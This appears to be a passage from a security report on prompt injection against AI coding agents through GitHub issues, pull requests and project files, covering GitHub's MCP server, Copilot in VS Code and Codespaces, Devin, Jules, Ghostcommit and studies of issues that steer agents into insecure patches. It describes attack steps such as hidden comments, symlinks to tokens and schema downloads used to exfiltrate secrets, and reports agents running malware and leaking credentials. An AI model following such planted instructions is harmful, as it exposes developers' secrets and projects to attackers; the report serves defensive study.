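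Four months later, GitHub (2025) announced the filter for hidden text and Lockdown mode. The filter removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text hidden in code blocks. Lockdown mode withholds text in public repositories if the text's author lacks push access. DevClass had reported an early proposal for such a mode soon after Invariant's article, and called it interesting but crude because it would hide many useful contributions.

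Lockdown mode comes closest of the server changes to contradicting Invariant's claim, because it works without the client's help and regardless of how an outsider words an issue. But the user in the demonstration had asked about the open issues of a public project, and outsiders may have written most of those. GitHub's guidance for automated workflows lists sorting issues, planning work from them and detecting spam as reasons to turn the mode off. The server can therefore stop the attack only by withholding text that the user asked for. The mode suits a team whose agent works only on the team's own issues.

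GitHub's documentation also leaves some doubt about what the mode covers. It describes a general restriction on outsiders' content, but its list of affected tools includes only those that read a single issue or pull request and its comments, sub-issues and reviews. The list omits the tools that read files and a pull request's code changes. It also omits the tool that lists a repository's issues, although GitHub's definitions on the software documentation site pkg.go.dev classify that tool's results as text an attacker can control. The list may be incomplete, so a project that relies on the mode should test it with an outsider's issue.

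In August, Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reported a small test on the MCP server's own repository. Lockdown mode blocked an issue from an outsider, but also one from someone who probably had push access. In both cases, the tester's token couldn't look up the issue author's rights, so the server returned an error instead of the issue. Returning an error is the safe way to fail and matches Proulx's advice about unexpected values, but it makes the mode impractical for people who want an agent to follow a project they don't belong to.

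The mode also had a flaw when several people shared a server. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, it used the first user's credentials to check authors' permissions for every user. A wrong result could let an outsider's text reach the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* recommends version 1.1.2, which fixes the flaw.

### Labels that the client has to enforce

GitHub and Microsoft have also tried to stop the leak without hiding the issue. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* recounts the attack and describes an optional feature that labels a tool's results as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The client combines the labels of everything the agent reads, so one untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted and one private item makes it private.

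Applied to Invariant's demonstration, this works as follows:

1. The agent reads the planted issue, which is untrusted and public.
2. It reads a private repository, whose files are trusted and private.
3. The agent's context is now untrusted and private.
4. The agent tries to open a public pull request, and the client blocks the call or asks the user.

This is less restrictive than Invariant's rule, because the agent can combine content from several public repositories, or several private ones, without interruption. The client interrupts only when the agent has read both outsiders' text and private data and is about to publish something. The user sees fewer prompts and may read them more carefully.

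Microsoft says that issues from private repositories are labelled trusted, while the label definitions on pkg.go.dev classify the contents of every issue as untrusted. Treating every issue as untrusted seems wiser, because a trusted account can pass on an outsider's text.

The server only supplies the labels, and the client must act on them. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, can do this only for selected tools from GitHub's server, and the feature is experimental and must be turned on by the user. A client that doesn't use the labels will still open the pull request. This supports Invariant's claim that GitHub can't solve the problem in the server alone, at least if the agent is to keep reading outsiders' issues.

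The labels do little to prevent malicious code under the policy that stops the leak. If the agent reads a public issue and changes the same public repository, no private data is involved, so Microsoft's design lets the agent finish without asking anyone. Microsoft also describes a stricter policy that never lets untrusted data influence a consequential action. That would prevent the malicious change, but the agent would then need a person's approval to fix a bug that a stranger reported.

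### Code execution through Anthropic's Git server

*Three Flaws in Anthropic MCP Git Server Enable File Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a later case that came closer to malicious code, though it involved a different server and no malicious commit. The article reports on work by the security company Cyata on Anthropic's server, which gives a model access to Git, the program that records the history of a project's files. Cyata mentioned a poisoned issue description, a README and a web page as ways to reach the model.

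If the developer had also connected a server that could write files, planted instructions could make the agent prepare a repository whose settings caused Git to run the attacker's code. That code ran on the developer's computer rather than entering the project through a pull request. The attacker may then be able to use the developer's credentials to change the project, but Cyata's published scenario does not include this step.

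Unlike the leak that Invariant demonstrated, this attack depended on ordinary programming errors. The server accepted paths outside its assigned repository and passed some arguments to Git without checking them. Anthropic could therefore fix these errors, and by December 2025 it had added the missing checks and removed the tool for creating repositories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* reports that Cyata advised users to review which servers they combine, particularly Git and file access. An agent connected to both can still write and commit harmful code if it follows a planted request, because writing and committing code are normal uses of those tools.

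## Agents working in a developer's editor or cloud workspace

In Cyata's scenario, the attacker's code ran on the developer's computer and never entered the project. This is a common result when an agent works in the developer's own environment. An agent in a code editor can read the files in the open folder and run shell commands. It can often also reach credentials stored on the same machine, such as a GitHub token or database keys. In a cloud workspace, the agent has these tools on a rented machine, which holds a copy of the project and the tokens needed to work on it.

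An attacker who controls such an agent can make it send them a token, then use the token to push a malicious commit later, so the agent doesn't have to write the backdoor itself. Reviewing the agent's pull requests doesn't prevent this, because the agent may not open any. P(accept) is then the chance that the user, or a rule in the product, allows a particular command or web request. In the published attacks on these agents, the product usually allowed the decisive action without requiring the user's approval.

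### GitHub's review of Copilot Chat in VS Code

In 2025, Michael Stepankin tested GitHub's Copilot extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The extension's agent mode lets Copilot use tools as well as answer questions. In his tests, the user only asked what an issue was about. The model called a tool to fetch the issue, and VS Code added the result to the conversation and sent the whole conversation back to the model. VS Code labels the question and the issue separately, but according to GitHub, the model still receives them as one text.

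VS Code relied mainly on confirmation prompts, asking the user before it ran sensitive tools or any tool from an MCP server. Asking about every call would have been tedious, so it ran some standard tools, including the one that reads files, without a prompt. Stepankin found three ways to make the model do something harmful without triggering any prompt.

| Tool | Why no prompt stopped it | What the planted issue achieved | What changed |
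|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching a web page | A faulty check mistook an outside site for a trusted one | Copilot sent the user's GitHub token to Stepankin's site | VS Code asks before fetching from a new address |
| The editor's built-in browser | It was meant for local test sites but also opened outside ones | Copilot sent the token by this route | VS Code asks before opening a new address |
| Editing a file | VS Code saved the change before asking the user to keep or undo it | Copilot changed the editor's settings, and VS Code started a program of Stepankin's choice | The agent can no longer edit files outside the workspace |

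The last test only opened a calculator, but it did so before Stepankin could review the change. An attacker could have launched a harmful program the same way.

VS Code's designers had it save edits immediately because an agent often changes several files step by step. GitHub notes that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had reported a more direct use of the same behaviour, in which his attack changed a setting so that Copilot stopped asking for approval. When GitHub published its review, a test version of VS Code already asked for confirmation before an agent edited sensitive files such as settings, and GitHub planned to release this more widely.

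These changes don't stop the model from following instructions in an issue. Copilot can still read a file without asking, but it must now ask the user before opening an unfamiliar website. A user who only asked for a summary has good reason to refuse. This confirmation is less useful during a long debugging session, when the agent may legitimately need to open a dozen new pages.

Stepankin found that models often ignored the planted instructions at first, so he had to adapt the wording. Once a version worked, it tended to keep working. VS Code set the model's temperature to zero, which makes its answers vary less. This makes an agent more predictable for its user, but it also lets an attacker test a text in private and expect similar results elsewhere. A text that fails against one project will probably fail against others with the same model and a similar setup, and one that works once may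 work against many of them.

GitHub also advises users to open unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode, which turns off the Copilot Chat extension. This protects people looking at a stranger's code, but it does little for maintainers, who trust their own project and need the agent to work on it but also receive issues from strangers. Maintainers can more practically follow GitHub's other suggestion, which is to run the agent in an isolated container or in a Codespace, GitHub's online workspace.

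### RoguePilot and the token in the Codespace

A Codespace keeps the agent off the developer's own computer, but it contains a token for the repository. Orca Security showed how an outsider could steal that token through an issue, in an attack it named RoguePilot. The Hacker News reported the attack in February 2026.

GitHub lets developers open a Codespace from an issue. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca, noticed that Copilot then immediately received the issue's description as a prompt. He first tested this with a visible request for a dark colour scheme, followed by an instruction to talk like a pirate, which Copilot followed. For the attack, he hid the instructions in an HTML comment.

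The developer had to open the Codespace with an agent but didn't have to type anything. In Stepankin's tests, the issue reached the model as a tool result, which the model is supposed to treat as data. In the Codespace, the issue replaced the user's request, so training the model to distrust tool results would have given less protection.

The attack then went through these steps:

1. Copilot followed the hidden text and downloaded the files of a pull request that the attacker had prepared.
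2. One of the files was a symbolic link, a file that only points to another file. It pointed to the place where the Codespace stored its token.
3. Copilot read the link and so obtained the token. A rule was supposed to keep Copilot inside the project's folder, but it didn't check where links led.
4. Copilot created a data file that referred to a web address, with the token included in the address.
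5. The editor requested that address automatically, and the attacker's server received the token.

The last step used a feature of VS Code. A data file can name a schema, which describes the format the data should have, and the editor downloads the schema to check the file. The editor made this request itself, without a tool call to a website, so a confirmation prompt on Copilot's web tools would not have covered it. GitHub had found two tools in its own review that could send data out of the editor, and this feature was another route.

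According to Orca Security, the token usually gives read and write access to only the repository in use. The attacker could therefore read the code and push malicious commits without further help from Copilot. Orca calls this a full repository takeover. It demonstrated the theft of the token but doesn't describe using it to make a commit. Read and write access also doesn't necessarily include control over the project's settings or members. If the project requires a review before changes reach its main branch, that rule should still apply to someone using the stolen token. The token also gave access to less than the classic GitHub tokens that some developers give to MCP servers.

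The Hacker News says Microsoft patched the flaw after Orca reported it. Orca says GitHub responded promptly and worked with it throughout the repair. Neither explains which step of the attack no longer works. If GitHub only stopped the automatic download of schemas, a planted issue could still steer Copilot in a Codespace, which might send data out another way. If GitHub only stopped passing the issue's description to Copilot automatically, the text would still reach the model whenever a developer asked about the issue.

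Orca says vendors should not prompt an agent automatically with text from an issue, let it follow links out of the workspace or download schemas without strict limits. It also recommends giving tokens fewer permissions and shorter lifetimes to reduce the damage if one is stolen. The code editor Cursor had already turned off automatic schema downloads by default, after Nisimi and another researcher, Ari Marzouk, found a vulnerability there.

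### Rehberger's reports on Devin and Google Jules

Almost every day in August 2025, Rehberger published a report on a security flaw in an AI product. Most of the reports appeared in his blog's series about coding agents. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper on the project, counts more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities and describes a pattern many of them share. An injected instruction turns the agent into a confused deputy, which then calls a tool without anyone's approval.

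Five of the reports include an attack that started from a GitHub issue. These five reports cover two agents that work on cloud machines with little supervision, Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules.

| Agent | What the user asked for | What the planted issue led to |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | Look into an issue | Devin downloaded malware and ran it |
| Devin | Investigate the latest open issue | Devin sent its stored secrets to an outside server |
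| Jules | Look at an issue | Jules sent a source file to an outside server |
| Jules | Explore an issue | Jules downloaded malware and ran it |
| Jules | Work on an issue | Jules added an extra function to the code and ran it |

Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes an issue that mentioned a support tool for debugging. Devin followed the link to Rehberger's site and downloaded the supposed tool. The file failed to run at first because it lacked execute permission. Devin granted the permission and ran the file again, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. A good debugging agent has to work around errors like this one, but no separate check determined whether the error was an ordinary fault or a security protection.

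In the second attack on Devin, the user asked it to investigate the latest open issue, so an attacker only had to file an issue at the right time to give Devin instructions. Embrace the Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means* reports that Devin made several mistakes in the command for sending the data but corrected them itself. In another test, Devin pasted access tokens for Slack, a chat service, and Jira, a task tracker, into an outside website. Stolen tokens like these can cause damage outside the repository, such as exposing a company's chat messages, which a rule protecting the main branch can't prevent.

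Google's Jules proposed a plan and waited for the user's approval before other agents carried it out, a safeguard that Devin seems to have lacked. Rehberger considers this a good design, but Embrace the Red's *Google Jules* shows that the planning agent could open web addresses. It read a source file and sent it to Rehberger's server before there was a plan to approve.

Jules also approved the plan automatically if the user did nothing. Embrace the Red's *Jules Zombie Agent* says that the delay was 20 seconds at first and later two minutes. In Rehberger's test, the plan contained the steps for downloading malware, and Jules carried them out when the time ran out. Many users would not have been watching, because people use cloud agents partly so they can do something else. If the user added a task later in the same session, Jules didn't propose a new plan at all.

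The remaining Jules report, Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, comes closest to an attack on a project's code. The visible text contained a request for a harmless comment in the program, and invisible Unicode characters contained instructions to add another function, then compile and run the result. Jules followed both. The test shows that an outsider could choose code for Jules to write, but the added function only printed a message, so the test does not establish whether Jules would have written an obvious backdoor.

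Rehberger repeated the first part of the test after Google let users start Jules by adding a label to an issue. Jules copied the issue's text, including the invisible characters, into its task. These characters didn't appear on Jules's page either, but the steps of the proposed plan described the extra function. A user who expanded those steps could have found the attack before Jules wrote any code. Rehberger adds that models don't always follow invisible text, but he doesn't say how often they do.

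### What the vendors did about the reports

Rehberger told Cognition about the Devin attacks on 6 April 2025. Embrace the Red reports that Cognition acknowledged the message within days but had not answered his questions about a fix more than 120 days later.

Part of the problem was that Google's Gemini models followed invisible text. Rehberger first reported this in February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. According to Embrace the Red, the models were less capable then, and the weakness became more serious with Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Rehberger reported the attacks on Jules in May 2025. By 15 August, Google had moved Jules from beta to general release but, as far as he could tell, had not fully fixed the weaknesses. It had asked to see his articles in advance but had not told him the status of the fixes.

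Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, suggests that vendors mostly left flaws open when fixing them would have made the product much less useful. This is convincing for shell access, since an agent that can't run commands can't test its own work. It is less convincing for other parts of these attacks. An agent can wait for approval instead of approving its own plan, though this adds some delay. Vendors can also restrict internet access. Rehberger points out that OpenAI's Codex, another cloud agent, blocked it by default and let users turn it on when they needed it. But the list of permitted sites that OpenAI suggested for Codex had the same gap as Copilot's firewall. Willison notes that it included a domain where anyone could rent a server.

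Rehberger also reported two attacks on OpenHands, an open-source agent from All Hands AI, but both used instructions on a web page, not in an issue. In Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, the user told the agent to visit the page, and the agent then downloaded and ran malware. Rehberger names issues as another likely route but doesn't demonstrate it. The other attack stole a GitHub token.

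All Hands AI received the reports on 13 March 2025. At the end of that month it confirmed that someone would look at them, but it did not answer Rehberger's later questions. Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* says that a response arrived on the day he published, 148 days after his report. Five days later, Brennan (2025) acknowledged the danger in *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents* on the OpenHands blog. He explained that even curl, a standard command for fetching web pages, exposes an agent to planted instructions and gives it a way to send data out.

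### Ghostcommit and instructions that were already merged

In the attacks on Devin and Jules, a user pointed the agent at a stranger's text. Ghostcommit, a proof of concept from July 2026, didn't need a user to do this because the attacker's text was already in the project when the agent started. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* attributes Ghostcommit to Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group.

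The attacker opened a pull request that added instructions for coding agents, and the project's maintainers merged it. Later, a developer asked an agent to write a routine piece of the software. The agent read the project's instructions before starting, as agents normally do. It then opened the project's .env file, which holds the passwords and keys the software needs to run, and copied the contents in encoded form into a new source file. Once the developer committed and published that file, the attacker could read the secrets.

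Developers usually keep the .env file out of the repository for this reason. The agent could still read it because it was working in the developer's folder. An agent given only the published repository would have had no .env file to copy.

Several defences that work against a planted issue also fail when the instructions are merged before the developer makes a request. Reading the request carefully would not have helped, because it contained nothing from an outsider. A filter that removes text by people outside the project would have let the instructions through, because they were in the project's own files and a maintainer had in effect approved them by merging the pull request.

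That merge was the attacker's first obstacle. NSFOCUS reports that the researchers examined 6,480 pull requests from 300 of the most active public repositories over 90 days. Of the merged pull requests, 73% had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. This suggests that review before merging is often weaker than project rules imply. The chance that a stranger's pull request gets merged without substantive review could be much lower than 73%, because the figure leaves out rejected pull requests and may include many by maintainers, whose colleagues trust them and let them merge their own work.

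Whether the agent then followed the attacker's instructions depended heavily on the product. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model copied the secrets into the source code when run in the coding tools Cursor and Google's Antigravity. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the model read the same instructions but refused, saying that it would be inappropriate to leak secrets. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried.

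The researchers concluded that the harness mattered more than the model. The harness is the software around the model that controls which files it receives, what standing instructions come with them and which actions need approval. Testing one model in several tools is a sensible way to separate the two influences, but it doesn't show which part of Claude Code made the difference. Without knowing that, the makers of Cursor and Antigravity can't simply copy the protection. Neither Malwarebytes nor NSFOCUS gives the number of runs behind the comparison. A few runs would be enough to show that a tool can leak secrets, but they couldn't rule out leaks from another tool.

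Claude Code's refusal also doesn't show that it is protected against leaks in general. Willison lists an August 2025 attack by Rehberger in which Claude Code sent data out through network commands that it ran without asking the user. The harness again determined the outcome, because its list of pre-approved commands was too broad.

Malwarebytes recommends restricting agents' access to secrets and watching for unusual attempts to read them. Restricting access is the stronger measure, because an agent can't copy a file it can't open, whether its instructions came from an issue, a web page or the project itself. But if the agent has to run the software to test a change, the software may not start without its keys. A developer can give the agent a separate set of keys with access only to test data, and keep the keys to the live service on another machine.

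## Issue reports that lead agents to write insecure fixes

In the Ghostcommit tests, Claude Code refused to copy secrets into the source code because the planted instructions were plainly a request to leak them. An outsider can avoid such a refusal by filing an issue that describes a real bug and suggests a technical change that looks harmless, such as logging more detail or adding a helper function. An agent that follows the suggestion fixes the bug but introduces a vulnerability.

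This attack requires less of the agent than the lock-file backdoor, which required Copilot to run a command and download a script. Here the agent only edits source code, as the maintainer wanted, so a firewall doesn't stop it. The attacker still needs a maintainer to start the agent and someone to accept the fix. The published experiments use the project's automated tests in place of a reviewer.

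### A fix that passes its tests and shows too much

Suppose a clinic's website lets patients look up an appointment by typing its code. Someone reports that the page rejects lowercase codes, and suggests that when a code matches nothing, the page should list the appointments with the closest codes so that people can spot typing errors. The agent makes both changes.

| Code typed | What the test checks | Before the fix | After the fix |
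|---|---|---|---|
| AB12 | The page shows the appointment | Pass | Pass |
| ab12 | The page shows the appointment | Fail | Pass |
| AB13, which doesn't exist | The page says it found no appointment | Pass | Pass |
| AB13, which doesn't exist | The page shows no other patient's details | Pass | Fail |

The project has only the first three tests, so the fix looks correct. But anyone who enters a made-up code now sees other patients' names and appointment times. The issue doesn't mention names or privacy, and the reporter may have meant well.

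A test checks the program against an example that somebody thought of in advance. Developers mostly write tests to check that a feature works, and they can't list everything a program must not do. On a public project, an attacker can also read the tests and see what they leave out.

Most of the experiments on this problem use SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A fix counts as correct if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that already passed still do. This standard is lenient even for judging whether code works. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset of SWE-bench. With these tests, the leading agents' scores fell by an average of 14.56 percentage points.

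Tests for security repairs have a similar gap. According to *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's Codex with the GPT-5.6 Sol model passed the checks for 97.3% of the 300 known security flaws in an older benchmark. Each check replays one way of triggering the flaw, so a patch can pass by suppressing only that crash. The agent may also have remembered the developers' published patches.

### Technical advice at the end of a bug report

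In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (2026, first released as a preprint in October 2025), Peng, Song and colleagues took bug reports from SWE-bench and added advice in the style of a helpful developer. The attacker can write the issue only once and knows nothing about the agent or its model. Peng and colleagues point out that an honest user could paste the same advice from a contaminated web page, and the agent could not tell the two cases apart.

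The advice was designed to introduce four types of weakness from CWE, a public catalogue of software weaknesses: exposure of sensitive information, cross-site scripting, code injection, and injection of database commands. Advice that led to exposure worked best by far. The issue suggested more detailed logging to help with debugging, and the resulting code wrote sensitive data to the log. GPT-5 mini in the OpenHands agent produced a working patch with this weakness in 40.7% of cases. Peng and colleagues think the logging advice succeeds because agents often add logging anyway, whereas they have learned to avoid running text as code.

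The harm such a patch can do depends on who can read the log. On a company's server, a few employees may have access, but an automated test job on a public project may publish its log to everyone.

The study's summary figures are easy to misread. Peng and colleagues report "overall" success rates of 18.1% to 62.9% for their 12 combinations of agent and model, but the highest average for any model is 14.0%, for Claude Sonnet 4. The averages appear to count the four weaknesses equally, and attacks seldom produced three of them. The "overall" rates mainly reflect exposure through logging.

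In another test, the researchers made the agent repeat every intermediate step of a run without the attack, leaving it free to write only the final patch. With the model Kimi K2, the logging advice still succeeded in 47.5% of cases, compared with 54.2% when the agent's steps were not fixed. Anyone monitoring the agent's actions before the patch would have seen an ordinary repair. Peng and colleagues attribute the attack's continued success to contamination of the model's internal state. A simpler description is that the advice was still in the model's input when it wrote the patch.

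### Bug reports with invented evidence

In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) put false evidence into the bug report instead of open advice. For example, a fabricated error message can suggest that the program lacks a certain piece of code. The agent then adds that code, which contains the weakness. The program runs it only for one particular input, so the ordinary tests never reach it.

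This attacker has more access than the one in Peng and colleagues' study, because a program could read the agent's patch and revise the issue up to ten times. Ten versions of one issue would attract attention on a real project, but an attacker could test them first on a private copy of the project with the same agent.

Chen and colleagues counted a patch as vulnerable if Bandit, a program that scans Python code for risky patterns, flagged a function that other code called. By this measure, 71% to 91% of the patches that passed the tests were vulnerable. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a weak model, had the highest share, but it repaired only 11% of the 300 bugs during the attack, so about 10% of all its attempts (0.11 × 0.91) produced a patch that passed the tests and was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4, the stronger model, was more dangerous in the same agent because it repaired 48% of the bugs. 78% of those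 patches were vulnerable, or about 37% of all its attempts.

Code that a scanner flags may not be exploitable, so the researchers wrote harmless test inputs to check. These triggered the weakness in 10% to 73% of the correct patches, depending on the agent and model. The researchers regard these shares as lower bounds because other inputs might have worked.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results can't show how often current models would write such patches.

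### The newest study

The most recent figures come from *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, September 2026). Two of the researchers had also worked on the invented-evidence attack. The team chose 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and wrote five altered versions of each issue, one for each type of weakness. Every model received the same 750 altered issues.

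On average, 51.7% of the attempts produced a patch that passed the tests and contained the intended weakness. The three models had similar rates, from 48.5% for DeepSeek-R to 54.0% for MiniMax-M2.5. The altered issues didn't make the agents noticeably worse at repairing bugs, so test failures didn't reveal the attack. GPT-5 mini repaired 63.5% of the bugs when given the altered issues, up from 55.3% with the original ones, perhaps because the added text contained detailed guidance.

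Trad and colleagues made the attack stronger in two ways. They tested each issue with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same agent and kept only texts that had led it to add the weakness, which a patient attacker could also do. They also used the developers' own fix to find which function the issue should mention. An attacker who reports an open bug doesn't have that fix and would need to identify the function from the code.

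The vulnerable code takes its dangerous input from environment variables, which are settings that a program receives from whoever starts it, so an outsider normally can't change them. The researchers confirmed the weaknesses by setting these variables themselves in a container. This shows that the code can be exploited with that input, but not that an outsider could supply it. On many projects, an attacker would first need another flaw that let them set the variables.

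The study also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, but only on the 206 issues that had worked against all three other models. It wrote a working but vulnerable patch for 176 of them (85.4%). Its rate over all 750 issues would therefore be at least 23%, even if it wrote no vulnerable patches for the 544 it wasn't tested on. Trad and colleagues suggest that better models may be more susceptible because they follow instructions more closely. This comparison can't support that suggestion, because the 206 issues were selected because the other three models had failed on all of them.

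None of the three studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 or the other recent models on which Nakibly and Babo replayed planted commands. A model that resists a hidden command might still follow a plausible technical suggestion.

| | Peng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Trad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Writes the issue once | Revises the issue after seeing the agent's patches | Writes the issue once, after a rehearsal on another model |
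| Agents | Mini-SWE-Agent, SWE-Agent, OpenHands | Mini-SWE-Agent, SWE-Agent, ExpeRepair | Mini-SWE-Agent |
| Models | Qwen3-Coder, Kimi K2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4; Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-R; Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset |
| Tasks | SWE-bench tasks, with four weaknesses | 300 from SWE-bench Lite | 150 from SWE-bench Verified, with five weaknesses |
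| Test for a correct patch | Passes the project's tests | Passes the project's tests | Passes the project's tests |
| Test for a vulnerability | Contains the chosen weakness | Bandit flags code that the program calls | A program finds the weakness connected to the repair, and a trial run triggers it |
| Success | 40.7% for exposure with GPT-5 mini in OpenHands | 71% to 91% of correct patches | 48.5% to 54.0% of all attempts |
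| Without an attack | 4.3% to 6.0% of correct patches vulnerable | Repair rate only | Repair rate only |

The success rates in the table have different denominators, so the higher rates in the middle column don't mean that the older attack was better. For a fairer comparison, Trad and colleagues reran that attack on 100 tasks with their three newer models, and it succeeded in 18.8% to 26.4% of attempts. This still doesn't clearly show that newer models resist the attack, because the researchers had to reconstruct the issues for four of the five weaknesses, and nobody had adapted the texts to the new models.

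### Insecure fixes without an attacker

People also write insecure fixes, particularly when someone gives them bad advice. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless we know how often the same agent writes insecure fixes without the attack and, ideally, how often programmers write them when given the same issue.

Peng and colleagues provide the first comparison, in which 4.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's correct patches for unaltered issues contained a weakness. The rates for the other three models ranged up to 6.0%. When only exposure through logging is counted, the advice raised Kimi K2's rate from 0.8% to 54.2% but only doubled Qwen3-Coder's, from 9.5% to 19.0%. Half of the Qwen3-Coder patches counted as successful attacks might therefore have been insecure without the advice.

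The other two studies don't report how many patches were vulnerable when the issue was unaltered. In Trad and colleagues' study, the issue text still almost certainly caused the weakness, because the check is for a specific helper function connected to a specific input, and an agent is very unlikely to produce that combination by chance. Without a figure for unaltered issues, though, it's unclear whether the attack adds much to the risk a project already accepts when it lets an agent write code.

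Studies disagree about whether agents introduce vulnerabilities when no one is attacking them. *Evaluating Software Development Agents* (2024) found no vulnerabilities in either the agents' patches or the maintainers'. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) found vulnerabilities in both agents' and developers' patches. OpenHands and SWE-Agent introduced the same kinds of weakness as the developers, including command injection, but in different places in the code.

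At the other extreme, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* contains 186 feature requests for which human programmers had committed vulnerable code. SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working solutions for 57% of the requests but secure ones for only 11.8%, so about four in five working solutions were insecure even though nobody had attacked the agent. This is partly because the set includes only tasks that had already led a person to write vulnerable code. Without an attack, the share of insecure patches thus ranges from zero to more than half, depending on the tasks and on how carefully the researchers check for vulnerabilities.

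None of the three attack studies compares agents with programmers who received the same altered issues, so they can't show that agents are easier to mislead than people. A tired volunteer might well also add the clinic's list of similar appointments.

The objection is weaker against the claim that these attacks are dangerous. An attacker who plants a suggestion chooses the weakness and its location in advance, so they don't have to search for it as they would for a programmer's accidental mistake. They can also send similar suggestions to many projects. The attacker has these advantages even if the attack only doubles the number of insecure patches.

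### What filters and scanners notice

A filter for hidden text misses such a suggestion because the suggestion is visible. A filter for suspicious instructions mostly fails too, because the text contains no instructions to ignore rules, reveal a password or deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues ran a detector for harmful language on their altered issues, and it caught almost none. A filter for unnatural text did worse than guessing, since a language model had worked the false evidence smoothly into the original report. Rewording the issue before the agent read it lowered the attack's success rate with Claude 3.7 Sonnet only from 77% to 75%.

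Trad and colleagues asked four language models to identify the altered issues. With detailed guidance on what to look for, the models were right 62.3% of the time on average. The published scores are consistent with a test set of five altered issues for every original. If that was the ratio, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught about 60% of the altered issues and almost never flagged an original. Such a model would be useful as an early warning, though an attacker could reword the issue and try again.

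The researchers also examined 600 cases that the judges missed even though they could see the patch. In 359 of these, the judge accepted the dangerous code as part of a normal repair or feature. In another 161, it looked for an open statement of bad intent and found none. Searching for malice works poorly against this attack because an honest reporter could have written the same sentence.

Code scanners work regardless of anyone's intentions, but they detect only certain patterns. Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6% of the successful patches, and Bandit only 10.4% to 13.2%. The best results came from giving a judge the issue, the patch and the scanner's findings together, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 classifying 75.8% of cases correctly. A judge with both the issue and the patch can check whether the bug required the added code, and a human reviewer can do the same. In the clinic example, accepting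 lowercase letters doesn't require a list of other people's appointments. A maintainer could ask the agent to fix the bug first and treat the list as a separate request.

General warnings to the agent help only a little. When Peng and colleagues told the agent to avoid risky patterns and protect private data, the success rate of the logging advice fell from 54.2% to 43.3% with Kimi K2 and from 19.0% to 17.9% with Qwen3-Coder.

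### The request in the Kings_Herald repository

A cruder request of this kind has appeared on a real project, Kings_Herald, the Discord game bot whose user asked a coding agent for a million points and for secrecy during review. The bot filed the request as issue 21 on 10 September 2026. The issue asked for a new chat command, and an HTML comment added that every use of the command should award the points and that the agent could disguise the player's name in the code if necessary.

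Nakibly and Babo, whose census found the issue, point out that the attack needs only an agent that treats a user's request as a specification. This issue is easier to catch than the texts in the controlled studies, because a filter that strips HTML comments would have removed the instruction, and the demand for secrecy would alert most people who saw it.

The reward alone would be harder to judge, because games often give special rewards to particular players and the agent can't tell from the text whether the owner approves of this one. An agent that builds whatever players ask for needs a rule for what players may decide, such as requiring the owner's consent for any change to the scoring.

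Nakibly and Babo describe the request but no resulting commit or pull request, so their account doesn't show that the project's agent complied. None of the five models in their offline replay carried out the request, but each gave only one response, with simulated tools. An agent needs several steps to write a new command, so the replay couldn't show whether any of these models would have added the reward later.

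## What GitHub and GitLab now restrict

A hosting platform can't tell whether a project's owner wants a requested change, such as giving one player in a game a million points, but it can limit what an agent does with the request. GitHub mostly relies on people with write access to start its Copilot cloud agent and check the agent's work. GitLab runs some of its agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access, and relies on the user's approval for the others.

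### Controls on GitHub's cloud agent

In November 2025, Zhade described three risks that GitHub's rules for its hosted agents are meant to address. An agent may leak data, it may follow planted instructions, or it may be unclear who the agent is acting for. The third risk arises whenever a maintainer assigns a stranger's issue to Copilot, because the stranger wrote the task but the maintainer started the work. GitHub treats the task as the maintainer's and names the maintainer as co-author of Copilot's commits. This makes the maintainer accountable, but Copilot still works from the stranger's text.

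The table lists the default controls that GitHub described in June 2026. For each control, the last column gives an outcome that it would not prevent on its own.

| Control | Precondition it weakens | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with write access can start the agent | Start | A maintainer assigns a stranger's issue, and Copilot adds a backdoor |
| The agent never receives outsiders' comments | Access | The planted text is in the issue's title or body |
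| GitHub filters hidden text | Access | A visible suggestion leads to an insecure fix |
| The agent can push to only one branch | Rights | Copilot puts private data or a backdoor on that branch |
| A person must review and merge the pull request | Acceptance | The reviewer misses the backdoor |
| CI workflows wait for a person's approval | Acceptance | Someone approves a workflow that leaks the project's secrets |
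| A firewall limits internet access | Rights | Copilot downloads a script from an allowed site |
| GitHub logs each session | Acceptance, if the reviewer reads the log | Copilot leaks data before anyone reads the log |

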